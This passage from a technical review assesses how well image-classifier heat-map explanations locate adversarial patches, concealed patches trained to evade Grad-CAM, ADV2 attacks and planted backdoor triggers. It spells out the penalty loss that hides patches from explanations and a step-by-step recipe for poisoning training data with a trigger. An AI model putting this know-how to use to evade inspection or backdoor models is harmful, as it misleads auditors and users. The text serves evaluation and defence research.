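| | Share of gradient in patch, 16 pixels wide | Share of gradient in patch, 32 pixels wide | Peak inside patch, 16 pixels wide | Peak inside patch, 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.55% | 2.08% | 0.25% | 0.61% |
| DeiT-small | 2.21% | 6.31% | 9.63% | 12.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.38% | 1.31% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
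| DeiT-tiny | 1.33% | 4.97% | 6.49% | 10.16% |

Gu's group doesn't give the chance levels, which are the patch's share of the image. The ResNet-50 result looks worse against them, because the patch received almost exactly the share of the gradient that a uniform map would give it. On the transformers the patch received about two and a half to four times that share, but more than 93 per cent of the gradient still lay outside it, so a user looking at the map could easily miss the patch.

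The researchers attribute the difference to attention, because a single adversarial tile can receive most of the attention weight. When they smoothed these weights, the attacks succeeded less often, which supports this explanation. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small neighbourhoods, resisted the patches about as well as convolutional networks did. The gradient results for DeiT may therefore not apply to Swin.

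The same study helps to explain why Karmon's single-image squares stopped working when moved by one pixel. The shift could have broken their alignment with the network's subsampling grid. A ResNet reduces the image's width by a factor of 32 in total, so a shift of exactly 32 pixels preserves the alignment, yet Gu's patches fooled the ResNets less than 1 per cent of the time after such a shift. Misalignment therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the patches must also have depended on their surroundings or position. On DeiT-tiny, patches still worked in about 29 per cent of cases after a shift of exactly one tile, compared with about 2 per cent after a shift of one pixel.

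### Why LIME came first and last

Göpfert and colleagues compared three explanation methods on 608 noise attacks against Inception v3. They used 20 pixel budgets per attack, each set by LIME's segments, for a total of 12,160 comparisons. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), the mean ranks by intersection over union were 1.36 for LIME, 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for plain gradients. The Hamming-based similarity measure gave almost the same ranks.

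If we ignore ties, LIME's mean rank of 1.36 means it came first in between 64 and 82 per cent of the comparisons. But ranks don't show how well any method found the attacked region. Göpfert's group shows the overlap for only one example, in which all three methods did better than random pixels.

Lin, Shafiee and colleagues got the opposite result for LIME. They pasted universal patches of five sizes onto 410 ImageNet photographs, at random positions and angles. They then explained a ResNet-50's predictions with LIME and three other methods: SHAP, which estimates each part's average contribution over many combinations of parts; Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines; and GSInquire, from their own group. The ranges below cover the five patch sizes.

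| Method | Intersection over union with the patch | Images where removing the marked pixels changed the class or halved the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4–1.5% | 9–11% |
| SHAP | 2.9–3.5% | 36–43% |
| Expected Gradients | 1.8–2.6% | 35–43% |
| GSInquire | 13.9–20.0% | 65–69% |

The removal figures contain a small error. The paper also gives a stricter score that counts only changes of class. It should therefore never be higher than the score in the table, but it is higher in almost every case. The differences are at most 1.3 percentage points and don't affect the ranking.

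More seriously, the group doesn't report how much of the image each method marked. If a method marks random pixels over an area much smaller than the patch, its intersection over union roughly equals the share of the image it marks. SHAP's score of 3 per cent could therefore be no better than chance if the method marked 3 per cent of the image. LIME, at 0.4 per cent, probably missed the patch almost entirely, because even one of its segments normally covers more of the image than that.

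The two rankings don't strictly contradict each other, since LIME is the only method they share. LIME beat plain gradients and guided backpropagation in one study and lost to three other methods in the other. But its near-total failure to find large, garish patches still needs an explanation, and the studies differ in several ways that could have contributed to it.

The regions Göpfert attacked were segments of similar colour, so their borders probably matched those of LIME's segments fairly well, although the two segmentation programs were different. Lin's patches had many colours, so LIME may have split each one into several segments. Universal patches also have to work from many positions and angles, which could make parts of each patch redundant, and LIME's top segment can then lie in the background. This is less likely with a single-image attack on one colour segment.

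Göpfert's pixel budget also favoured LIME. Gradient maps scatter their highest scores across the image, so their top pixels can't fill a compact region, even if they are densest there. In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) criticised the comparison for this reason and designed one in which every method selected from the same segments.

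### Testing segments instead of pixels

Hoedt's group attacked whole images with faint noise, divided the noise into segments, and ranked the segments with each explanation method. For gradient methods, the group ranked segments by the average absolute score of their pixels. It then added only the noise from the three highest-ranked segments to the clean image and checked whether the prediction still changed. This is a recovery test in reverse, and it needs no mask because the tester can add the noise to each segment separately.

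The group tested 13 methods on five convolutional networks, using a tenth of the ImageNet validation set. It divided each image into 16 equal squares and, separately, into about 11 irregular segments of nearby pixels with similar colours. The table gives the share of images whose prediction changed, for the two networks used in the earlier studies.

| Network and segments | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
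|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, colour segments | 40.9% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Inception v3, squares | 15.1% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50, colour segments | 44.7% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-50, squares | 17.5% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

With colour segments, LIME came first on both networks, so the change from Inception v3 to ResNet-50 can't by itself explain its poor result in Lin's study. With squares, LIME's lead almost disappeared. Segment shape evidently matters a great deal, but size may matter just as much. A LIME weight estimates the effect of a whole segment, so large segments tend to get large weights. The gradient scores were averages per pixel, so they did not favour large segments in this way. LIME may therefore have chosen larger colour segments, which carried more of the noise. It could not gain this advantage when the segments were equal squares.

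Averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, or taking their variance, didn't reliably help. Taking the variance raised the rate for plain gradients from 26.5 to 36.7 per cent on Inception v3 but lowered it from 57.8 to 54.8 per cent on AlexNet. All methods did best on AlexNet, which Hoedt's group takes as a sign that simpler networks are easier to explain. But the attack on AlexNet could change each pixel by twice as much as the attacks on the other networks, so the noise in any three segments may have been stronger.

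The audio experiment extends one from *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021). The classifier decides whether a short excerpt of music contains singing. It works on a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, which LIME divides into rectangles. Noise from LIME's top three rectangles changed 32 per cent of predictions from "sing" to "no sing" and 41 per cent in the other direction. Choosing the rectangles with the strongest noise instead changed more predictions for almost any number of rectangles.

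This simple rule needs the clean recording, which an explanation method doesn't have, but it is still a useful comparison because it shows that better choices of three rectangles existed. The image results don't show this, because the explanation methods did about as well as the simple rule or slightly better. Noise spread over a whole image may need more than three segments to work, whichever ones a method picks. A tester could check this by trying all 560 ways of choosing three squares from 16 and recording how often at least one succeeds.

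Hoedt's group also made localised attacks by keeping only the strongest segments of noise and selecting examples in which the remaining noise still changed the prediction. When a single rectangle of a spectrogram contained all the noise, LIME ranked that rectangle first in fewer than half of cases. On Inception v3, every image method missed the single attacked segment in most cases, whether the segments were squares or regions of similar colour. These results are stronger evidence against the methods than the three-segment test, because noise in one known segment was enough to change the prediction.

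### Transformers and models of images and text

Later work suggests that these rankings may not hold for newer networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks didn't reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and the related Grad-CAM++ were best at pointing to natural objects on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers that use linear attention, a simplified form of attention. Scoring the maps against the objects' exact outlines instead of boxes around them showed that much of the methods' apparent success came from the box score being too easy.

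*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) also documents several procedures that share the name Grad-CAM on transformers. Some treat the tiles as positions in a convolutional layer and average the gradients over them, much as the original method does. Others multiply the gradients by individual attention weights and combine the results. Subramanya's figure of 76.3 per cent therefore can't be used to predict the result of "Grad-CAM" on a transformer, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to specify the version and the layer.

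Transformers also allow a method called attention rollout, which follows attention through the layers by the rule

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) · R_{L−1}

Here A_L is the table of attention weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each tile's description that passes through unchanged. The heat map shows how much each tile contributes to the summary from which the network makes its prediction. In the examples that Gu and colleagues display, rollout marks the adversarial patch clearly. But the formula doesn't contain a class, so the maps for "soccer ball" and "French bulldog" are identical and can't show which class the patch supports.

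*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the localised test on a transformer, although the altered regions weren't attacks. Their network detects AI-generated product photographs. They took 368 photographs in which an image generator had inserted an object or repainted a region, and tested whether deleting the pixels marked by a heat map lowered the detector's score more than deleting random pixels.

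The first detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no heat map beat the random one. With a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random one. Methods that cover parts of the image did best and attention rollout came third, while no version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. The first detector's failure illustrates why testers discard failed attacks.

The edits provide a less exact ground truth than a localised attack. For one of the image generators, a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the region specified for editing. The map that best located the edited pixels did no better than a fixed blob in the centre of the image, which suggests many of the edits were near the centre. Patches in the corners avoid that problem.

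There is still little evidence on models that process images and text together. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) studied heat maps that show how similar each image tile is to a word in the user's query. They found the maps fragile and often misleading, and built a dataset to measure how well such maps locate the relevant tiles.

Written words could provide a simple localised attack on these models. *Dyslexify* (2025) pasted the name of a wrong class at a random place on each image and gave the images to versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A linear classifier could identify the pasted class from the model's final layer with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The study used these images to find which parts of the model process written words. A tester who recorded where each word was could use the same images to score heat maps, without optimising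 a patch.

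## Patches trained to stay out of the explanation

An attacker who optimises a patch only to change the prediction doesn't control which regions the heat map highlights. But the attacker can also train the patch to keep the heat map away from itself, which makes it a concealed patch. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, in *Towards Hiding Adversarial Examples from Network Interpretation* (2018), imagine an adversarial patch printed on the back of a pedestrian's T-shirt causing a self-driving car to crash. A heat map could lead investigators to an ordinary patch, and so to the person wearing it, but they might miss a concealed one.

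### The added penalty

To train such patches, Subramanya and colleagues add a second term to the cross-entropy loss:

ℓ(z) = −log p(t | x′) + λ · Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ · Ĝᵢⱼ(x′)

Here x′ is the image with the patch z pasted in, m is the mask, and Ĝ is the Grad-CAM map for the target class, divided by its total so that the scores add up to one. The sum is therefore the same energy ratio that the test later measures. Grad-CAM is computed from gradients and activations, so a program can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the heat map. The program then updates the patch by the same rule as before.

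The weight λ sets how much of the target's probability the attacker will give up for a lower energy ratio. In the main experiment it was 0.05, so hiding a patch completely lowers the loss by at most 0.05, about as much as raising the target's probability from 95 to 100 per cent. If another class has the highest probability, the target's probability is at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. At this weight, a hidden patch that fails therefore always has a higher loss than a visible patch that succeeds with near certainty.

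The code that Subramanya and colleagues released applies λ to the cross-entropy instead of to the heat-map term, and divides the energy ratio by 16, the number of grid positions under the patch. In the paper's notation, this is equivalent to a λ of 1.25, 25 times the published value. The code also drops the cross-entropy term whenever the target class is the top prediction. A successful patch with an energy ratio of 0.76 then has a loss of 0.95, while a fully hidden patch that narrowly fails, with a target probability of 45 per cent, has a lower loss of 0.80. The code is a demonstration that handles one image at a time, so it may differ from the program behind the published results. If that program used the same weighting, the weighting would help to explain why many concealed patches failed.

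It could also make the successful patches weaker. For a concealed patch, the code stops optimising for a wider lead once the target class is ahead, so the target may finish barely ahead. The code keeps raising the target's probability for at least 250 rounds when it trains an ordinary patch. Comparing the two kinds may therefore mix the effect of concealment with a difference in strength.

### How well the patches hid

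The table compares ordinary and concealed patches on the same networks. The last row gives the averages that Subramanya and colleagues later published for universal patches, one for each of GAIN's 20 classes.

| Network and attack | Success, ordinary | Success, concealed | Energy ratio, ordinary | Energy ratio, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, targeted | 99.98% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 6.8% |
| VGG19, untargeted | 99.94% | 99.95% | 50.9% | 2.6% |
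| ResNet-34, targeted | 100.0% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |
| GAIN, targeted | 94.3% | 94.7% | 37.9% | 3.2% |
| GAIN, universal | 98.8% | 93.6% | 69.6% | 0.9% |

Grad-CAM did no better than the chance level of 8.2 per cent on any of the concealed patches. Concealment reduced the attacks' success by widely varying amounts. On VGG19, 22 per cent of the targeted attacks missed the target class, mostly because the network predicted a third class, and only 3 per cent of the images kept their source class. On GAIN, hiding a patch made for a single image did not reduce the attack's success, even though GAIN's training with object outlines was meant to improve its heat maps.

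The untargeted result is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it looks, because the main object may support the new class too.

The universal patches had to work on photographs that the attacker had not used in training. Most of the drop in their success rate came from one class, "cow", where the concealed patch worked on 34.3 per cent of images, while the other 19 classes averaged about 97 per cent. For "bus", where Grad-CAM had missed even the ordinary patch, success rose from 92.6 per cent with the ordinary patch to 99.9 per cent with the concealed one, so the penalty doesn't always make an attack less effective.

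The workshop paper reports the same success rates for VGG19 as the later version but lower energy ratios, 58.4 per cent for ordinary targeted patches and 5.2 per cent for concealed ones. All four of its energy ratios are lower by the same factor, about 1.31, so the relative drop is the same in both versions. Subramanya and colleagues therefore seem to have corrected the scale of their measurements.

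A concealed patch may still be noticeable because it leaves a hole in the heat map, which most software would colour blue. To avoid this, Subramanya's group trained patches in the top-left corner to draw some of the score to the top-right corner. They raised λ to 0.75 and ran 1,000 rounds. The top-right corner's share of the score rose from 1.7 to 7.6 per cent, close to the uniform level, and the attack reached its target on 83.5 per cent of images. But the patch still received 15.0 per cent of the score, nearly twice its share of the image area. This might fool someone glancing at the heat map, but the energy ratio would still be above chance.

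### Whether failed attacks distort the averages

Subramanya and colleagues' averages probably include failed attacks, which the standard recipe discards. They don't mention discarding any, the workshop paper describes an evaluation on all 50,000 images, and the released code draws the map for the target class whether or not the attack succeeded.

A target-class map means something different after a failed attack, because there is no wrong prediction of the target class to explain. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), which uses Grad-CAM to illustrate another kind of attack, explains that the map then shows regions that support the target's logit, but not strongly enough to make the target the top prediction.

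Failed attacks can't explain the drop in the average energy ratio from more than 60 per cent. Even if the heat maps of all the failed attacks on VGG19 gave the patch no score, the successful attacks would need an average ratio of only 8.7 per cent (6.8 / 0.779) to produce the reported average. The same calculation gives at most 9.1 per cent on ResNet-34 and 5.7 per cent on DenseNet-121. Results for individual images could still vary, and the paper shows one example in which Grad-CAM partly marks a concealed patch.

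### Where the evidence went

The patches could have exploited Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients on VGG19, but not on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, where the averaging changes nothing. In these two networks, the target's logit is, apart from a constant, the average of the values that Grad-CAM computes at each position before it discards the negative ones. So if the map puts only 8.2 per cent of its score on the patch, most of the positive evidence in the last layer lies elsewhere.

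A patch could do this by changing activations beyond its own borders, since the receptive fields of neighbouring positions overlap. The released code for VGG19 penalises only the 16 positions directly under the patch, so nothing discourages high scores right beside it.

The patch could also work mainly by lowering the logits of competing classes, which a map for the target's logit doesn't show. But with a target drawn at random from ImageNet, the patch would have to suppress hundreds of competitors at once, so this probably explains only part of the result.

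Subramanya's paper does not report the share of the score in a narrow band around the patch, or the target's logit before and after the attack. Both are simple to measure and would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Partial transfer to occlusion

Subramanya's group also ran sliding-window occlusion on GAIN, using the patches trained against Grad-CAM. The occlusion energy ratio fell from 80.4 per cent for ordinary patches to 31.6 per cent for concealed ones, although the loss did not include occlusion. If the patches had only exploited a flaw in Grad-CAM's formula, we would expect occlusion to mark them about as strongly as before. The extra training must have changed how the network responds to the patch, or at least how strongly it responds.

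But occlusion still found the patches to some extent, because 31.6 per cent is almost four times their share of the image. The average pixel inside a concealed patch received about five times the score of the average pixel outside it, compared with about 46 times for ordinary patches. A user looking for the most important region might well still find the patch, depending on how concentrated the rest of the score was.

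The drop could just mean that the concealed patches were weaker. In the earlier "soccer ball" example, the patch added 12 points to the logit, and its correct share of the score was 86 per cent. If it had added only 3 points, its correct share would have been 60 per cent, and a weaker mark on the occlusion map would have been accurate, even if the patch still changed the prediction. To rule this out, a tester could train ordinary patches until they gave the target class the same lead as the concealed ones, then compare the two groups' occlusion maps.

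Occlusion may also have missed the patch because the patch has several interchangeable parts, so that when the small box covers one, the others still have the same effect. Running occlusion again with a box large enough to cover the whole patch would show whether this was the reason.

*Adversarial Attacks for Network Interpretation* reports that an attack tuned for Grad-CAM transfers to its predecessor, CAM. This is less surprising than transfer to occlusion. CAM weights the same late-layer activations by the final layer's weights, so the two methods give nearly identical maps on networks with global average pooling.

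### Accuracy or resistance to manipulation

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that "popular interpretation algorithms are not highlighting the true cause of the prediction". One objection is that their test measures how well Grad-CAM resists manipulation, not how accurate it is on ordinary images. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values, and the attacker searched the possible combinations for a patch that Grad-CAM would fail to highlight. The existence of such a patch doesn't establish how often Grad-CAM misses the cause in images that nobody has manipulated.

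We already distinguish a classifier's accuracy under attack from its accuracy on ordinary photographs. VGG19 labels 74 per cent of the clean validation images correctly, and untargeted patches change nearly all of its predictions.

The patch caused the prediction even if the attacker trained it to stay out of the explanation, so a heat map that leaves it out has missed the cause. The user also can't tell from the map that anything is wrong.

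Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. One successful concealed patch refutes the claim that Grad-CAM always marks what changed a prediction, but not the claim that it usually does. The 76.3 per cent for ordinary patches is better evidence on that second claim. Which claim matters depends on the use. An investigator looking for an attack has to expect an opponent who knows about heat maps, and so needs to know the worst case. Someone debugging a classifier on holiday photographs mostly needs to know the typical error.

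Grad-CAM's map for the target class may describe the last layer reasonably well without showing which pixels changed the prediction. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* avoids this problem by treating Grad-CAM as a rough guide to location that doesn't "establish causal contribution". This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that attracted auditors to heat maps, which is that they show what caused a prediction.

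Grad-CAM also missed some patches that weren't trained with Subramanya's penalty. It almost completely missed the ordinary universal patches for "bus" and "plant". *IAP* (2025) describes patches designed to be hard for people to see. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch for 53.7 per cent of the attacked images on ResNet-50, and for more than 70 per cent on the other networks. The *IAP* result is relevant to the test only if the maps explain the target class. The measure is also harsh, because it uses only the highest point of the map. A random point would miss a patch covering 8 per cent of the image 92 per cent of the time, so a map that misses 70 per cent of the time could still locate the patch much better than chance.

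A more informative experiment would measure how much hiding the patch from the explanation lowers the attack's success rate. A tester could increase λ step by step and record the energy ratio and the success rate at each value. If hiding from one explanation method lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points and hiding from another doesn't lower it at all, the first method is harder to deceive. Subramanya's results suggest that the drop depends heavily on the network, but the settings differed too much between networks for a direct comparison.

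### Attacks that choose the whole heat map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), go further and let the attacker choose the entire heat map. Their attack, ADV2, makes small changes to every pixel and minimises

−log p(t | x′) + λ · Σᵢ (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ*)²

where h(x′) is the heat map of the attacked image and h* is the map the attacker wants. No pixel may change by more than a small cap ε. The attacker usually sets h* to the heat map of the clean image, so that a person checking the explanation sees nothing unusual.

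The researchers tested four explanation methods: plain gradients, CAM, MASK and RTS. MASK searches for a small region whose replacement with noise sharply lowers the probability of the predicted class. RTS trains a separate network to produce the heat map in a single pass. Each method needed its own version of the attack. For plain gradients, the attacker has to differentiate the gradient itself, which gives almost no useful information in a network built from ReLUs, because the slope of a ReLU is constant on either side of zero. The researchers therefore used a smooth approximation to that slope during the attack.

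On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, ADV2 produced the target class in at least 96 per cent of attempts, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. The heat maps closely resembled those of the clean images, and their overlap, measured as intersection over union, was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS. In a test on a skin-lesion classifier, the overlap was above 0.62 for every method.

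These results show that a normal-looking heat map doesn't prove an image is safe. The heat maps may still be correct, because ADV2 changes every pixel and so there is no known region to check them against. The altered dog may really supply the evidence for "soccer ball".

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* describes another experiment, which comes closer to providing a known correct answer. It involved choosing a random rectangle or circle in each image and making the heat map mark only that shape. The attack still succeeded in at least 99 per cent of cases. The CAM map differed from the chosen shape by an average of 0.04 per pixel, and from the clean image's map by 0.50. Plain gradients were harder to control, with differences of 0.10 and 0.16 respectively.

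Even here, the network's evidence for the target class may have come from the chosen shape, since the attacker could change the pixels there too. A tester could check this by restoring the clean pixels outside the shape. If the network still predicted the target class, the marked pixels would be enough to produce the wrong prediction. If it predicted the source class again, the map would have left out pixels that the attack needed.

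The researchers also offer a proof that integrated gradients limits such attacks. If the clean image is the baseline, the scores add up to the rise in the target's probability, so the sum of their absolute values must be at least as large as that rise. But this constrains only the total, not how it is spread across pixels. A user with a black baseline would also get a different map. The researchers accept that the bound may be too loose to stop an attack.

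### Whether an attack on one method deceives another

If an attack on one explanation method rarely worked on others, users could protect themselves by comparing several methods. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making ADV2 images against each method and explaining them with the other three. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the heat maps of the attacked and clean images on a ResNet, so a low number means the attack stayed hidden. The last row shows an ordinary attack, which doesn't target the heat map.

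| Attack made against | CAM | MASK | RTS | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| MASK | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| RTS | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradients | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| No method | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The researchers conclude that transfer is low, because most attacks were much harder to notice with the method they were made against than with the others. Attacks on CAM did partly transfer, lowering the difference for MASK from 0.28 to 0.18 and for RTS from 0.22 to 0.13. The MASK result fits the partial transfer from Grad-CAM to occlusion on GAIN, since MASK, like occlusion, works by altering parts of the image. But attacks made against MASK were easier to notice with every other method than ordinary attacks were.

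Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, found similarly weak transfer. Their attacks were meant to give an image the heat map of a different image without changing the predicted class. On VGG16, attacks that succeeded against guided backpropagation mostly failed against layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Averaging and other defences

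Rieger and Hansen's defence is to scale each method's heat map to a total of one and take the average. They assume that a true explanation exists and show that

average error of the methods = error of the average map + disagreement between the methods

where all three quantities are mean squared differences. The average map therefore can't have a larger error than the methods have on average, but it can still be worse than the best of them.

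In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) then attacked an average of plain gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, assuming that the attacker knew the exact mixture. On 100 images, the attack raised the correlation with the attacker's chosen map by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. They describe the result as robust against manipulation, but an increase of 0.54 is still large, so it would be safer to say that averaging makes manipulation harder.

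Averaging could also make an explanation less accurate. Each map sums to one, so the energy ratio of the average map is the average of the separate ratios. For the concealed patches on GAIN, combining Grad-CAM at 3.2 per cent with occlusion at 31.6 per cent would give 17.4 per cent, which is better than Grad-CAM but much worse than occlusion alone. Comparing the two maps would be more useful here, since a large disagreement could be a sign that one of them is wrong. An attacker who expected this comparison could add a penalty for each method.

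Another option is to train the explanation method to withstand attacks. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* describes retraining RTS on ADV2 images with a loss that rewards it for giving attacked and clean images different heat maps. The retrained version responded more strongly to attacks, but the loss rewards a change in the map whether or not the new map marks the right pixels. Localised attacks could test this, because the mask shows where the change should appear.

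*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) replaces the single-class map with a contrastive one. It mainly addresses attackers who train the model itself to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps without affecting its decisions, and Piland and colleagues report that it isn't susceptible to this. A contrastive map could also reveal a concealed patch that works by lowering the competing classes' scores. It would help less against a patch that moves its evidence to neighbouring positions, and an attacker could put the contrastive map into the loss in place of Grad-CAM. Piland and colleagues also say that DiffGradCAM matches Grad-CAM when there is no attack, so it would probably keep any errors Grad-CAM makes on ordinary images.

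Defences that use explanations to find and remove patches face the same problem. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) covers the pixels associated with the visual concepts that most influence a prediction. This defence performs better than PatchCleanser, an established defence, without being given the patch's size. But the paper leaves open whether an attacker could avoid the mask with a patch that manipulates the concepts. It also warns that the defence could mask pixels next to the patch instead of the patch. Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet more strictly, against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

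## Triggers trained into the model

An adversarial patch exploits weaknesses that a network already has, so the tester has little control over what the patch looks like. A tester who can retrain the network can instead choose a pattern and train the network to respond to it. This produces a backdoored model, and the pattern is called its trigger. The tester knows the trigger's position, so they can check whether an explanation method identifies that position.

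### Planting the trigger

The usual method works by altering the training data:

1. Choose a pattern v, a mask m for its position, and a target class t.
2. Stamp the pattern on a small share of the training images, in the same way as a patch, and change the labels of those images to t.
3. Train the network on the altered collection, so that it learns to classify clean images correctly and triggered images as t.
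4. Check both abilities on new images.
5. Stamp the trigger on test images, compute the heat map for t, and compare it with m.

The causal argument is the same as for a patch, since restoring the clean pixels restores the original prediction. But the tester controls the trigger's shape, colour, texture, size and position, and can vary one at a time. One trigger works on nearly every photograph, so the tester doesn't need to repeat a search for each image. The network's training images also included the trigger, so its response is less likely to be an accident of unfamiliar input.

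The drawback is that the heat maps explain a retrained model that nobody uses. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, retraining lowered accuracy. Their VGG16 networks with a single trigger classified 69 or 70 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the original network, and AlexNet fell from 57 per cent to between 42 and 50. Even when accuracy hardly changes, an explanation method that works on the backdoored model may not work equally well on the original.

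### Seven methods on 36 models

Lin and colleagues trained 36 backdoored models on ImageNet, using VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half the models had one trigger, a grey square of 20, 40 or 60 pixels a side, placed either in the bottom-right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight small triggers each, one per target class, which differed in texture, colour or shape. They drew 100 test images and explained the models' predictions with seven methods. One method, feature ablation, divides the image into a grid of blocks and covers one block at a time.

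The table gives the results for VGG16 with the largest trigger. The recovering rates come from restoring the whole box drawn from each heat map.

| Method | Intersection over union, corner | Intersection over union, random place | Recovering rate, corner | Recovering rate, random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.27 | 0.47 | 24% | 84% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.28 | 0.58 | 36% | 82% |
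| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.23 | 24% | 22% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.70 | 37% | 91% |
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.10 | 45% | 9% |
| Feature ablation | 0.50 | 0.38 | 64% | 35% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.42 | 60% | 68% |

Occlusion went from the best of the seven methods to the worst by intersection over union when the trigger moved from the corner to random places. On all three networks, its score fell most with the largest trigger. On VGG16, it fell by 0.07 with the smallest trigger, 0.12 with the middle one and 0.44 with the largest. Lin and colleagues blame the fixed positions of the windows, which may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. If that were the main reason, the score should fall most with the smallest trigger, because a misalignment of a few pixels is a larger part of its width.

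Redundancy seems a more likely explanation, since a network that has learned to find a grey square anywhere may respond to whatever part of it the window leaves visible. In any case, the corner and random results come from separately trained models, so moving the trigger changed what the network had learned as well as the location the explanation method had to identify.

In the recovery test, LIME had the highest recovering rate, or tied for it, on 14 of the 18 models with eight triggers, and its rate was at least 96 per cent on 16 of the 18. But its outlines were often poor. For triggers that differed in shape, its intersection over union was between 0.13 and 0.18 on all six models. A box that contained a whole 20 by 20 pixel trigger and scored 0.17 would be about 48 pixels a side, with nearly six times the trigger's area. The paper's conclusion that only LIME reveals the entire trigger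 therefore describes how much of the trigger LIME covers, not how closely LIME outlines it.

Some of these figures probably rest on very few images. For triggers of different shapes at random places, all seven recovering rates on VGG16 are multiples of a quarter and all seven on ResNet-50 are multiples of a seventh, as we would expect if only four images had qualified for the test on VGG16 and seven on ResNet-50. LIME's two lowest results among the eight-trigger models, 75 and 86 per cent, are among these rates.

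Plain gradients did badly on VGG16 when the corner trigger was large, and the group found that the gradients marked only the area around the trigger's edges. That may not have been entirely a mistake, because the inside of a plain grey square carries little information and the network may have relied on the edges. Even then, restoring a strip along one edge wouldn't undo the attack, because it would leave a slightly smaller grey rectangle with a new edge.

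A similar problem explains the AlexNet example described earlier, where a nearly perfect heat map guided the restoration but the few trigger pixels left behind could still cause the wrong prediction. Lin and colleagues conclude that it is hard to defend a network by using heat maps to cut triggers out of images. The example also raises doubt about treating the planted trigger as the correct answer when judging heat maps, because if a few pixels are enough, the network doesn't need the whole trigger.

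### Whether the network responds only to the planted trigger

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "trigger generalisation" for cases where patterns other than the planted one also produce the target class. If the network has learned to respond to one corner of the trigger, a heat map that marks only that corner is correct, but it gets a low intersection over union because the mask covers the whole trigger.

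The group first corrected the scoring and repeated the test with a ResNet-18 on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (traffic signs), using triggers of nine white pixels. It took absolute values of the gradients for every method that uses them, and scored the marked pixels themselves instead of a box around them. The change that mattered most was marking as many pixels as the trigger contained instead of applying a fixed threshold.

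The corrections moved LIME from joint last place to first and changed the other methods' places much less. LIME's mean rank among the seven methods went from 6.25 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 6.50 to 1.25 on GTSRB. When the trigger was a white square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, LIME's intersection over union rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Occlusion came second on both datasets. Grad-CAM stayed last, with scores at or near zero. Its maps are smooth, so its nine highest pixels cluster around a single peak, and all nine miss the trigger if that peak is slightly off.

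One of the seven results looks like a programming error. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation have identical scores in every corrected test, to four decimal places where the paper gives that many. The two methods normally produce very different maps, so the program probably never applied the guided backpropagation rule.

Ya and colleagues looked for other effective triggers using Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a small mask and pattern that send most images to a given class. They ran it 1,000 times on each backdoored network from random starting points. Every run found a pattern that worked about as well as the planted trigger or better. On CIFAR-10, only 42 per cent of these patterns had an intersection over union with the planted trigger above 0.3. On GTSRB, 87 per cent passed a lower threshold of 0.18.

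The researchers then used some of the discovered patterns as triggers and scored the explanation methods again. LIME's mean rank worsened from 1.00 to 2.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.25 to 3.00 on GTSRB. They take this as evidence that the test is unreliable.

This objection combines two problems with different consequences. If the network responds to only part of the planted trigger, the mask is too large, and a good explanation can lose points. But if the network would also respond to a different pattern elsewhere, the mask is still correct for any image that doesn't contain that pattern, because the planted trigger is the only difference between the triggered image and the clean one.

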